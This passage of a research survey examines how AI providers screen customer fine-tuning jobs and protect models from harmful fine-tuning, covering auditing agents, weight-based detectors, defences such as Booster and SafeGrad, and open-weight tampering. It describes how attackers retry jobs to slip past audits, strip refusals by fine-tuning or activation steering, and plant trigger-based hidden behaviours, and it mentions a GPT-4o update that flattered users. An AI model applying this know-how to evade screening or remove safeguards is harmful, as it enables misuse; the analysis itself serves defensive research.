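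That limits what a provider can fairly do with a flag. Refusing the job inconveniences an honest customer, but closing the account would punish about 18 honest customers for every attacker. If the provider only refuses the job, the attacker can try again. Each attempt has a 56.2% chance of being caught, so if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has an 82% chance of getting at least one model through.

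The provider could reduce false alarms by running three audits on every job and acting only if at least two flag it. If the audits' errors are independent, this would wrongly flag only about 3 harmless jobs among the 10,000 and still catch about 6 of the 10 malicious ones. About two-thirds of the flagged jobs would then be malicious, but auditing would cost three times as much.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes a harmless model look suspicious is still there in the next audit. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of a different auditing method, audited 48 clean models three times, changing only the random seed. Three of the four false positives came from the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in almost every answer because its task called for it. The method could not tell this harmless habit from a planted one. If half of the 100 wrong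 flags in the example above recurred every time, three audits would still leave about 51 of them, and only one flag in ten would be right.

An auditor that misses a certain kind of harmful job once will probably miss it again, so the 56.2% average catch rate may combine jobs it nearly always catches with jobs it hardly ever catches.

Egler and colleagues tried a more careful way of repeating audits. They ran ten audits of a job using only the data and questions, then gave all ten reports to another auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving its own score. This method caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, whereas a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%. The improvement suggests that many harmless models had received high scores because one auditor fixated on a misleading detail. But finding no false positives in 100 trials would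 be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or 300 wrong flags in 10,000 jobs.

A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average, so cost is not the main obstacle. Ten audits and a final one would add roughly a tenth, or somewhat more, to the price of such a job. Auditing small jobs is harder to justify on price alone. Qi and colleagues' ten-example job cost less than 20 cents, so one audit would have cost at least five times as much as the training.

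Human review could remove many of the wrong flags. In the example, people would have to look at about 106 of the 10,000 jobs, which is manageable. A reviewer who judged nine out of ten correctly would leave about 5 malicious jobs and 10 harmless ones blocked, so one in three of the remaining flags would be right. A reviewer who got only 63% right, as the researchers did in Ye and colleagues' test, would leave 37 harmless jobs blocked and release 2 of the malicious jobs that the auditor had caught. Reviewing flagged jobs would be easier than the researchers' task because the auditor's report can include the model's harmful answers, but someone would still have to read the customer's data.

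Vetting customers works differently, because it makes malicious jobs rarer. Suppose vetting kept out nine of the ten attackers. The service would be much safer, but with only one malicious job in 10,000, about 179 of every 180 jobs the auditor flagged would be harmless. The provider's staff might well stop taking the flags seriously.

Vetting is better used to choose which jobs to audit. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs come from customers the provider knows nothing about, and those jobs include nine of the ten malicious ones. Auditing only these 1,000 would catch about 5 malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 10. Skipping the other 9,000 would miss few malicious jobs, as long as the provider has guessed correctly which customers it can trust.

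| Procedure | Malicious jobs caught, of 10 | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit of every job | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| Two flags out of three audits, independent errors | 5.9 | 3 | 67% |
| The same, but half the wrong flags always recur | 5.9 | 51 | 10% |
| One audit, then a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 5.1 | 10 | 34% |
| One audit, then a reviewer who is right 63% of the time | 3.5 | 37 | 9% |
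| One audit of the 1,000 jobs from unknown customers | 5.1 | 10 | 34% |

Every screening setup in these rows misses at least four of the ten malicious jobs. Repetition and review mostly protect honest customers. To catch more attackers, a provider needs an auditor that can see more.

### Evidence in the weights

Egler and colleagues' auditor could use only the data and the model's answers. A provider also has the weights, and most auditing research from 2026 uses them.

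These studies usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It can mislead here because it covers all thresholds, while a provider can use only the strictest ones. In the auditing-agent study, reading the data alone had a higher AUROC than using all the tools (0.849 against 0.811), yet caught less than half as much at a 1% false positive rate.

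TRACE, a method from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, looks only at how fine-tuning changed the weights. The researchers first train reference models from the same starting point, some on harmful answers and others on refusals or ordinary tasks. Averaging the weight changes gives a typical harmful change, μ_C, and a typical harmless one, μ_N. The method then finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the customer's change, and scores the job by the harmful part of the mixture:

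$$\Delta\theta \approx \gamma_C\, \mu_C + \gamma_N\, \mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

If the best fit has γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score is a position between two reference points, so 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful.

On four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.91 when the harmful and harmless jobs resembled the reference jobs, and between 0.99 and 1.00 in three other tests. In one of those three, all the models were trained on the same harmful requests, but half learned to comply and half to refuse. A filter that reacts to alarming words in the requests could not tell these two groups apart. Models with higher TRACE scores also tended to comply more often when the researchers attacked them with harmful requests.

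This could ease the privacy problem, since the provider would not have to read the customer's data or the model's answers. But TRACE detects only the kinds of harm in its reference set. On models with hidden behaviour triggered by a certain phrase, its AUROC was 0.23, so it tended to rank the harmful models as safer than the harmless ones. Adding reference models of that kind raised the AUROC to 0.72, which is still poor.

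The score also follows the share of harmful examples in the file more closely than their number. Souly and colleagues found that hidden behaviours depend on the number rather than the share, so a low score is less reassuring for a large file than for a small one.

Results for such methods don't always hold up in other tests. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and reports a perfect AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the training data was harmful. Its main experiments used a model with half a billion weights, tiny by current standards. When Bao and colleagues tried CANARY on larger models, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because they were testing a rival to their own method and had to adapt it, but the drop is very large.

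Even if screening caught every malicious job, most flags could still be wrong when malicious jobs are rare. Parekh's suggested threshold keeps the false positive rate below 2.5%. At a rate of 2.5%, a provider with 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, would flag those 10 and about 250 harmless ones, so about one flag in 26 would be right.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to get a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. They train a small addition to the weights on hundreds of models whose behaviour they know, then attach it to a new model and ask that model about unusual behaviour. They tested the method on nine versions of an open-weight Llama model that had been covertly trained to answer harmful requests. In 57.8% of runs, at least one of the method's five best guesses named the behaviour, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the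 nine models.

That is close to the auditing agent's 56.2%, but the two figures are not comparable because Shenoy and colleagues did not fix a false positive rate. They acknowledge that their rate is high and that the addition often makes ordinary models report habits they don't have. For now, its results would serve better as leads for an auditor to check than as a reason to block a job.

A provider can also monitor a model after approving it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights most and records how strongly ordinary requests activate them. It then flags any request whose activation falls outside the usual range. In nine tests on models with hidden behaviours, the method caught 93% to 100% of the requests that triggered the behaviour, with a false positive rate below 1%.

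The 0.5% false-alarm rate is per request, not per fine-tuning job, so a customer who sends 100,000 harmless requests a day would set off 500 false alarms. A provider could withhold flagged answers, but could hardly suspend a customer over a flag. Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with hidden behaviours and models trained to forget a subject. A model that has simply stopped refusing may not stand out in the same way, in which case an ordinary filter on its answers might be more useful.

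## Can a provider train on customer data without losing safety?

A provider uses screening to decide whether a job goes ahead, but it also runs the training, so it can change how the model learns from the customer's file. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues tried the simplest change, mixing in safety examples that paired harmful requests with refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 100 harmful examples from their main experiment and up to 100 safety examples.

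| Safety examples added to 100 harmful ones | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

Even when the training data included one refusal for every harmful answer, the trained model fully carried out almost a quarter of the harmful requests, compared with 1.8% for the original model. Increasing the number of safety examples from 50 to 100 changed only about 11 of the trained model's 330 answers.

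Mixing in safety examples also helped only partly when the customer data was harmless. One pass through Alpaca had raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples added, the rate was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original model's rate. Qi and colleagues expected some shortfall because OpenAI's original safety training had used human feedback, whereas the added examples only taught the model to imitate written refusals.

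They suggested that closed services could make such safety data mandatory. The provider would add it after scanning the customer's file, so the data wouldn't get the file rejected, as can happen when honest customers include their own safety examples.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of other methods. Some harden the model before any customer trains it, some change the training run, and some repair the weights afterwards.

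### Hardening the model in advance

A provider has to harden a model only once, and every customer then starts from the hardened weights. Vaccine and Booster, two well-known methods, harden a model by simulating a later attack during safety training.

Vaccine finds the small change in the model's activations that would most weaken a refusal, makes that change, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This is meant to keep the model refusing when a customer's training shifts its activations.

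Booster works on the weights. At each step of safety training, it makes a small trial change towards harmful answers, measures how much more likely those answers became, and reverses the change. It then adjusts the weights so that the same kind of trial would achieve less. In symbols, it minimises

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda \left[ L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \varepsilon \frac{h}{|h|}\right) \right]$$

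L_safe is the penalty for failing to give safe answers, and L_harm is the penalty on a set of harmful answers, which is high when the model is unlikely to give them. The vector h is the direction in which L_harm rises fastest, ε is the size of the trial step, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. If one trial step cuts L_harm from 5.0 to 3.0, the bracket equals 2.0. Training pushes the bracket towards zero, so the same step might then cut L_harm only from 5.0 to 4.9.

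In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster into a method they called VaccineBooster. They hardened Llama-2-7B with each of the three methods, then trained each version on 500 harmful examples. Before this training, all three versions refused every test request. Afterwards, the Booster version refused 50%, the Vaccine version 30% and the combined version 20%, although OpenAI's moderation tool rated the combined version's answers as the least harmful.

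These percentages come from ten test requests and one run per method. A second run of the combined method with identical settings produced a 40% refusal rate instead of 20%. The paper acknowledges these limits and the lack of an unhardened model for comparison. Without one, nobody can tell how much any of the three methods helped.

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) started with a hardening step much like Booster's but adjusted its strength as training proceeded. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics problems and 20% harmful. A classifier judged 23.9% of the model's answers to harmful requests unsafe without hardening and 13.0% with hardening alone, so more than half of the unsafe answers still had to be prevented during the customer's training run.

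### Changing the training run

The provider can also add a safety term to the customer's objective. Mixing refusals into the training data is a crude way to do this. A method called Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and penalises large changes in the weights between phases. Other methods limit changes in the model's activations or in its predictions, as the 2024 method does for the first five tokens of an answer.

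A distance penalty can make the customer's task harder to learn, because it limits useful changes to the weights as well as harmful ones.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found that mixing and Lisa both weaken as the share of harmful data rises. They trained the open-weight model Gemma-3-4B-IT to judge whether film reviews were positive. With 100 safety examples mixed in, 3.1% of answers were unsafe when 5% of the data was harmful, and 37.5% were unsafe when 25% was harmful. With Lisa, the share of unsafe answers rose from 13.1% to 44.5%, not far below the 53.8% that ordinary training produced.

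Their explanation is that the customer's data and the safety data begin to pull the weights in opposite directions. SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's update that conflicts with safety. Let g be the change to the weights that a batch of the customer's data calls for, and s the change that a batch of safety data calls for. If g·s is negative, the two conflict, and the software replaces g with

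$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{|s|^2}\, s$$

For example, in a model with only two weights, g might be (3, −1) and s might be (0, 1). The customer's data would raise the first weight by 3 and lower the second by 1, while the safety data would raise the second by 1. The product g·s is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and |s|² is 1, so g′ = (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). The customer's update still raises the first weight by 3 but no longer lowers the second. SafeGrad then adds the safety update, for a total change of (3, 1).

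Plain mixing amounts to adding g and s without the projection, which in this example gives (3, 0) and does not reduce safety. But if the file held more harmful examples and g were (3, −4), mixing would give (3, −3), and the model would become less safe with every step. SafeGrad would still give (3, 1). In the film-review experiment, the share of unsafe answers with SafeGrad stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% at every level of harmful data tested.

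SafeGrad computes s from how far the model's predictions on harmful requests have drifted from the original model's, instead of from written refusals, so it needs fewer safety examples. With only ten, 4.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with 31.5% using written refusals. But the provider has to run the original model alongside the new one, and the method used nearly four times as much computing (memory multiplied by time) as ordinary training. A version with written refusals used about twice as much as ordinary training, but it left 11.7% of answers unsafe when 20% of the training data was harmful, compared with 4.4% for the full method.

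The projection acts only when the two updates conflict. Yi and colleagues measured the angle between them by cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was −0.16 for entirely harmful data and 0.02 for harmless data. On harmless data, the projection would therefore usually do nothing, and only the added safety update would protect the model. But harmless data can also weaken refusals, and the theory by Springer and colleagues allows for this even when training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions.

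Legitimate customer data can also conflict with the provider's safety examples. The hospital pharmacy from the first section wants the model to state doses it used to withhold. If the safety examples include refusals about drugs, the projection could remove the change the pharmacy is paying for.

Antibody reduces the influence of suspicious examples instead. For each example in a batch, the software compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer with how likely it is to give a stock refusal:

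$$r_i = \log \frac{p(\text{customer's answer} \mid x_i)}{p(\text{refusal} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here xᵢ is the request, wᵢ is the example's weight in the training step, and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a batch contains a mathematics problem with r = 2 and a harmful request with r = −1. With τ = 1, the problem gets a weight of 0.95 and the harmful request 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from the harmful answer.

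The weighting relies on the model's refusals to identify harmful examples. If training weakens those refusals, harmful examples gain weight and weaken them faster. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a step to the hardening stage that keeps refusals likely even after a simulated attack. In the mathematics experiment, unsafe answers fell from 13.0% with hardening alone to 4.4% with the weighting, and to 1.2% with the extra step.

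The protection began to fail when the researchers raised the learning rate to ten times their usual setting. OpenAI and Microsoft let customers adjust that rate, so a provider using Antibody might have to restrict the settings customers can choose. The weighting could also make it harder for an honest customer to train a classifier for threats, because the original model might tend to refuse many of the training examples.

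### Repairing the finished model

A provider can also leave the customer's training unchanged and repair the weights afterwards. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this after finding that models hardened with Vaccine or a similar method, RepNoise, still became unsafe as training went on, though more slowly than ordinary models.

The researchers first tried adding random noise to the trained weights. It did reduce harmful answers, but it also destroyed what the customer had paid for. At the strongest setting, accuracy on mathematics problems dropped to 0.7%. Panacea chooses the direction of the change instead of leaving it to chance:

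$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta + \rho\, \frac{h}{|h|}$$

As before, h is the direction in which the penalty on harmful answers rises fastest. The repair moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in that direction to make such answers less likely. The software computes this step during the customer's training, adjusts the weights so that the step will be effective, and applies it at the end. A larger ρ makes the model safer but worse at the task. For Llama-2-7B, trained on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the final step reduced the share of unsafe answers from 44.3% to 20.1%.

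Repair could be especially useful to a provider that already tests finished models. When harmless data has weakened a model's refusals, as in Qi and colleagues' hypothetical example of a school's AI tutor, the provider could repair the model and test it again rather than block it and leave the school without its tutor.

*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) repairs only two layers. To choose the layers, it scales each layer's weights up and down in the original model and counts how often the model refuses. It picks the layer that most increases refusals when strengthened and the one that most reduces them. After the customer's training, it trains a small LoRA addition to these two layers on 100 harmful requests with safe answers.

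For each request, the software compares the model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless requests, and switches the addition on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones. This protects the model's performance on the customer's task. When the researchers left the addition on for every request, accuracy at sorting news stories fell from 84.3% to 72.7%.

SLDR is therefore partly a filter, because any request that the switch classifies as harmless goes to the unrepaired model. On undisguised requests, SLDR reduced the share of unsafe answers almost to zero, even when all the training data was harmful. On one set of disguised requests, it reduced that share only from 66.8% to 61.5%.

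### How strong the evidence is

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with four of these methods, using results from the methods' developers. "Unsafe" is the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier marked unsafe. This is broader than the harmfulness rate, which counts only the worst answers.

| Method | Model | Customer's task | Harmful share of data | Unsafe: ordinary training | Unsafe: with method | Task score: ordinary training | Task score: with method |
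|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Gemma-3-4B-IT | Film reviews | 25% | 53.8% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Antibody | Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | 20% | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | General instructions | 20% | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| Panacea | Gemma-2-9B-It | Mathematics | 10% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 77.0% | 80.3% |
| Panacea | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mathematics | 10% | 47.2% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
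| SLDR | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Film reviews | 10% | 49.4% | 0.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

In most rows, the method makes the model much safer with little or no loss in task performance. The two Llama-2 rows are less encouraging. Antibody's matters more for a commercial service because many customers train on data that is more like general instructions than film reviews. On general instructions, Antibody left almost a quarter of the answers unsafe.

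Methods often do worse when other researchers test them. *Antibody* (Nguyen and colleagues) and *Panacea* (Wang and colleagues) both tested Booster on Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 training examples, a mathematics task and 20% harmful data. Booster cut unsafe answers from 23.9% to 9.1% in *Antibody*, but unsafe answers rose from 67.0% to 69.3% with Booster in *Panacea*. One difference is that *Panacea* used twice the learning rate, which a customer might well choose too.

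Lisa's results are even harder to reconcile. Two of the studies used it on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model trained on film reviews. Yi and colleagues found that 50.2% of answers were still unsafe, only slightly below the 53.1% after ordinary training, and that accuracy fell little. Zhang and colleagues found only 0.9% unsafe, down from 5.4%, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 73.7%. In another of their tests, a Llama 3.1 model trained on general instructions gave more unsafe answers with the Panacea repair (8.1%) than without it (4.7%).

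*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) surveyed 24 recent methods and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. In the paper's own comparison, Vaccine gave almost no protection when 30% of the training data was harmful. Lisa gave the most, but when the data was harmless it tended to leave models less safe than ordinary training did. A provider whose customers are nearly all honest might therefore lose more than it gained by using Lisa on every job.

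The simulated attacks are also fairly weak. They usually assume that between 5% and 25% of the file is harmful, whereas Qi and colleagues' ten-example file was entirely harmful. The harmful examples are overt, which makes them the easiest kind for data screening to catch. They also mostly come from BeaverTails, the same public collection that supplies the provider's safety data, which makes the attacks easier to defend against. When Wang and colleagues took the attacker's data from another source, Panacea only reduced the share of unsafe answers from 84.8% to 41.7% at 10% harmful data.

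An attacker who knew which method the provider used could design data to defeat it. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, and the main experiments in the other studies only mix standard harmful examples into a standard task. Except in the 2023 mixing experiment, all the models tested are open-weight and have between 4 and 9 billion weights. Large closed models may respond differently, and only their developers can easily test whether they do.

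Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether commercial services already use any of these methods, because customers do not see the training code. Anthropic's unexplained technique for fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku may have been a similar method. Whatever providers were doing in 2025 did not stop Murphy and colleagues. For now, providers have good reason to try these methods and to keep testing the finished models.

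### When someone else holds the weights

Most of these protections are programs that the provider runs. Someone who downloads a model can train it with ordinary software that adds no safety data, does no projection and gives harmful examples full weight. They can also skip the repair, or train the model again after it. They don't have to run SLDR's switch, which is separate code. *TamperBench* (Hossain et al., February 2026) likewise notes that protection during or after fine-tuning requires a provider in control, so only hardening done in advance can be included in released weights.

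Their results for hardening are poor. The five hardened models in their main comparison were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, published by the researchers who developed each method. One method, TAR, trains a model to withstand simulated tampering. It lowered the worst score on StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure of harmful help, by 0.12. But the TAR model had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with about 0.45 for the unhardened model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

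Another method, CRL, did reduce the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. The model hardened with CRL had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unhardened model. After deliberate attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

The researchers also applied seven hardening methods themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. On the two instruction-tuned models, Booster and three other methods barely changed average harmfulness after deliberate attacks. CTRL and a variant of Vaccine reduced the Llama models' exam scores to 0.09 or less, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Larger models seem no more resistant. In preliminary tests with only 64 harmful examples, harmfulness reached 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

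These scores are much worse than many of the methods' original papers suggest. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the most that any defence has withstood in outside tests is several hundred. Someone with downloaded weights can search for the best attack settings, as *TamperBench* did, as often as they like without anyone noticing.

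Hardening did better when the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the defences against that attack. Booster then cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every model scored 0.82 or higher with the same tuned defences.

A provider can cap the number of training steps, and its screening should remove some of the openly harmful examples. Nobody can impose these limits on a person who has a copy of the weights, so hardening that fails in a released model might still be worth having in a closed service.

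## What do released weights allow that a fine-tuning service does not?

People can often use a fine-tuning service to get a model that doesn't refuse requests, but they can't download its weights. The provider still handles every request and can switch the model off. Anyone who downloads released weights has a copy they can use for as long as they have a computer to run it on.

### Removing the refusals

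The two routes are most alike in what this person wants most, which is to remove a model's guardrails. Murphy and colleagues called the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, illusory and easy to remove, just like those of the closed models they had fine-tuned. A customer of a fine-tuning service can remove them fully once a job passes the service's screening. That may take several attempts, but even the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues missed about four in ten harmful jobs.

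The service is more convenient in one respect. It provides the computers, so a customer needs only a data file and a way to pay. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. The larger needs a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few people own, while the smaller runs on machines with 16. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing and skill that, at the frontier, this risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

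### Controlling the training

Someone with the released weights controls every part of training, including when to stop, whereas customers of a fine-tuning service control only part of it because the provider runs the job.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to choose when to stop training in *A Few Steps Further*. They took four open-weight models and hardened each one separately with each of six methods, including Vaccine and Booster. They then trained every hardened model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, once at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one they started from.

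Even a tiny rise would count towards that total, so the size of the rise matters more. The average rise was 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the six hardened versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up scoring within 0.013 of the unhardened one. However, one method kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

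Zloczower and colleagues say that hardening a model against fine-tuning generally fails because the developer has to move first. The developer hardens the model once, before release, and has to guess how long an attacker will train it. The attacker then has the finished weights and can train for longer than the developer guessed.

### Editing the model directly

No service described so far lets customers edit a model's internals. Besides fine-tuning a model, people with its weights can delete some of them, merge the model with another, store the weights less precisely, or steer the activations while the model is running (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

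Steering is the most relevant here because it can suppress a model's refusal direction without fine-tuning, which leaves no training file for anyone to screen. For someone who only wants to remove the refusals, it mostly achieves the same result as fine-tuning. It might matter more against a model that resists fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues note that researchers testing resistance to tampering have concentrated on fine-tuning, so nobody knows how much the other methods add.

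### Running it unobserved

Fine-tuning can remove the defences built into a model, but not the ones around it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on deployed AI systems, lists separate moderation classifiers, account limits and suspension from the platform as controls that a fine-tuner cannot remove without also controlling the platform. A provider can therefore withhold an answer that the altered model would give.

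Each provider decides how far to use this advantage. Microsoft lets customers adjust some of its filters, and Amazon stores neither requests nor answers for one of its services. Someone who wants to misuse a model might therefore find a service with few safeguards, but would still depend on the provider not to add more.

A developer who releases weights can publish a filter with them, but anyone running the model can leave it out. Tse and colleagues explain that a provider can also add hidden marks to the model's answers to identify them as written by AI, but people running their own copy can skip that step or remove the marks with further training.

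### Keeping it and passing it on

Released weights let people keep using a model after its developer tries to withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading that model over three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

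A customer can share a hosted model to a limited extent, by letting other people send requests through their account or by building a product on it. These users all depend on that one account, which the provider can close. A customer who loses access to the model keeps only the answers they have saved.

Released weights let one person modify a model and share the result with everyone else. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who never change a model's weights to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. They argue that the links between these groups matter more than any single group, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This already happens. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable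 safeguards, and that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

| Power | Fine-tuning service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Fully, once a job passes screening | Fully |
| Choosing the training method and its scale | Partly: data, some settings and the methods on offer | Fully, within the person's budget |
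| Editing the model's internals | Not at all | Fully |
| Running without output filters or logs | Partly: only as far as the provider allows | Fully |
| Keeping the model after discovery | Not at all, apart from saved answers | Fully |
| Passing it on | Partly: others can share the account but not have a copy | Fully |

### One fraud by both routes

Suppose a fraudster wants a model that will write convincing messages to cheat pensioners out of their savings. The dates are invented, but the steps follow the checks that providers describe.

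On the first day, the fraudster opens an account, pays by card and uploads a training file. The provider rejects it because it contains too many violations. The provider accepts a second file on the third day, the finished model passes its safety test, and the fraudster begins sending requests. The provider's filters block only some of the messages. On the twentieth day, the monitoring software detects the pattern, or a bank forwards a victim's complaint.

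The provider can now switch off the model and suspend the account within minutes, though it can't recall messages already sent. If it has kept logs, it can read what the fraudster asked for and when, which may help the police find victims who don't yet know they were defrauded. It can compare the training file with files from other accounts, in case the same person has several. The payment card and login records may lead to a name, though perhaps a stolen one.

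Some of this depends on how long the provider keeps its records. If it deletes logs after 30 days and discovers the fraud on day 45, it has lost the first 15 days of evidence.

With released weights, the fraudster may not have to train anything, since someone else has probably published a version of a suitable model with its safeguards removed. No provider screens a training file or tests the resulting model. When a victim complains on the twentieth day, the original model's developer has no logs to search and usually cannot tell whether its model wrote the message. The police can still trace the money and phone numbers, as they would in any fraud, and may seize the fraudster's computer. Seizing it would end this fraud, but every other copy of the modified model would still work.

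The developer can still ask a hosting site to take down the stripped version, which makes it harder to find, and can warn other companies. Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers study abuse of comparable closed models to learn what people are probably doing with downloaded ones. They concede that even with such indirect methods, the developer cannot see how people use its model.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

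The fraudster wants something that most language models can already do. A person who wants help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack may need to make a model more capable, and full control of the training ought to be most valuable for that purpose. OpenAI tried to measure how much that control adds before releasing gpt-oss-120b.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the model as they thought a very capable attacker would. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which hardly any real attacker would have.

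The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its score on a difficult science exam. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and material from experts. They trained another for cybersecurity, using 264 practice challenges in which the model had to break into a prepared system and find hidden text.

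The main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a determined person might get from a closed model by other means. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines their results with the expert scores in OpenAI's model card.

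| Test | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error | Higher |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above most individuals, below their most common answers |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek | Lower |
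| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher | Lower |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared | Not measured |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both at zero without hints | Not compared | Not measured |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

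Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browsing tool. On the long questions about threats, for example, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. A customer can also remove refusals through a fine-tuning service, and can connect many hosted models to a search tool without training them. The attack contributed little even to the clear lead on unpublished procedures, since the original gpt-oss was already ahead of the other open-weight models on that test.

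The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The original model had refused none of the tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. It had a browser but did not try to use it in 74% of attempts.

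A model reaches OpenAI's internal "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity even after the attack, and that its release might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology. So for this model, at the time, full control of the training gave an attacker little beyond the removal of refusals.

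OpenAI was judging its own product, so its results call for some caution. It did show the method to METR, an evaluator of AI models, to SecureBio and to the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. The comparison with other open-weight models makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same hostile training, which would have raised their scores too.

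The paper has other limitations that may have led it to underestimate what an attacker could add. Its training dataset was fairly small and its tools were simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and the researchers did not try putting it back. They doubted that this would help much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on more of this material.

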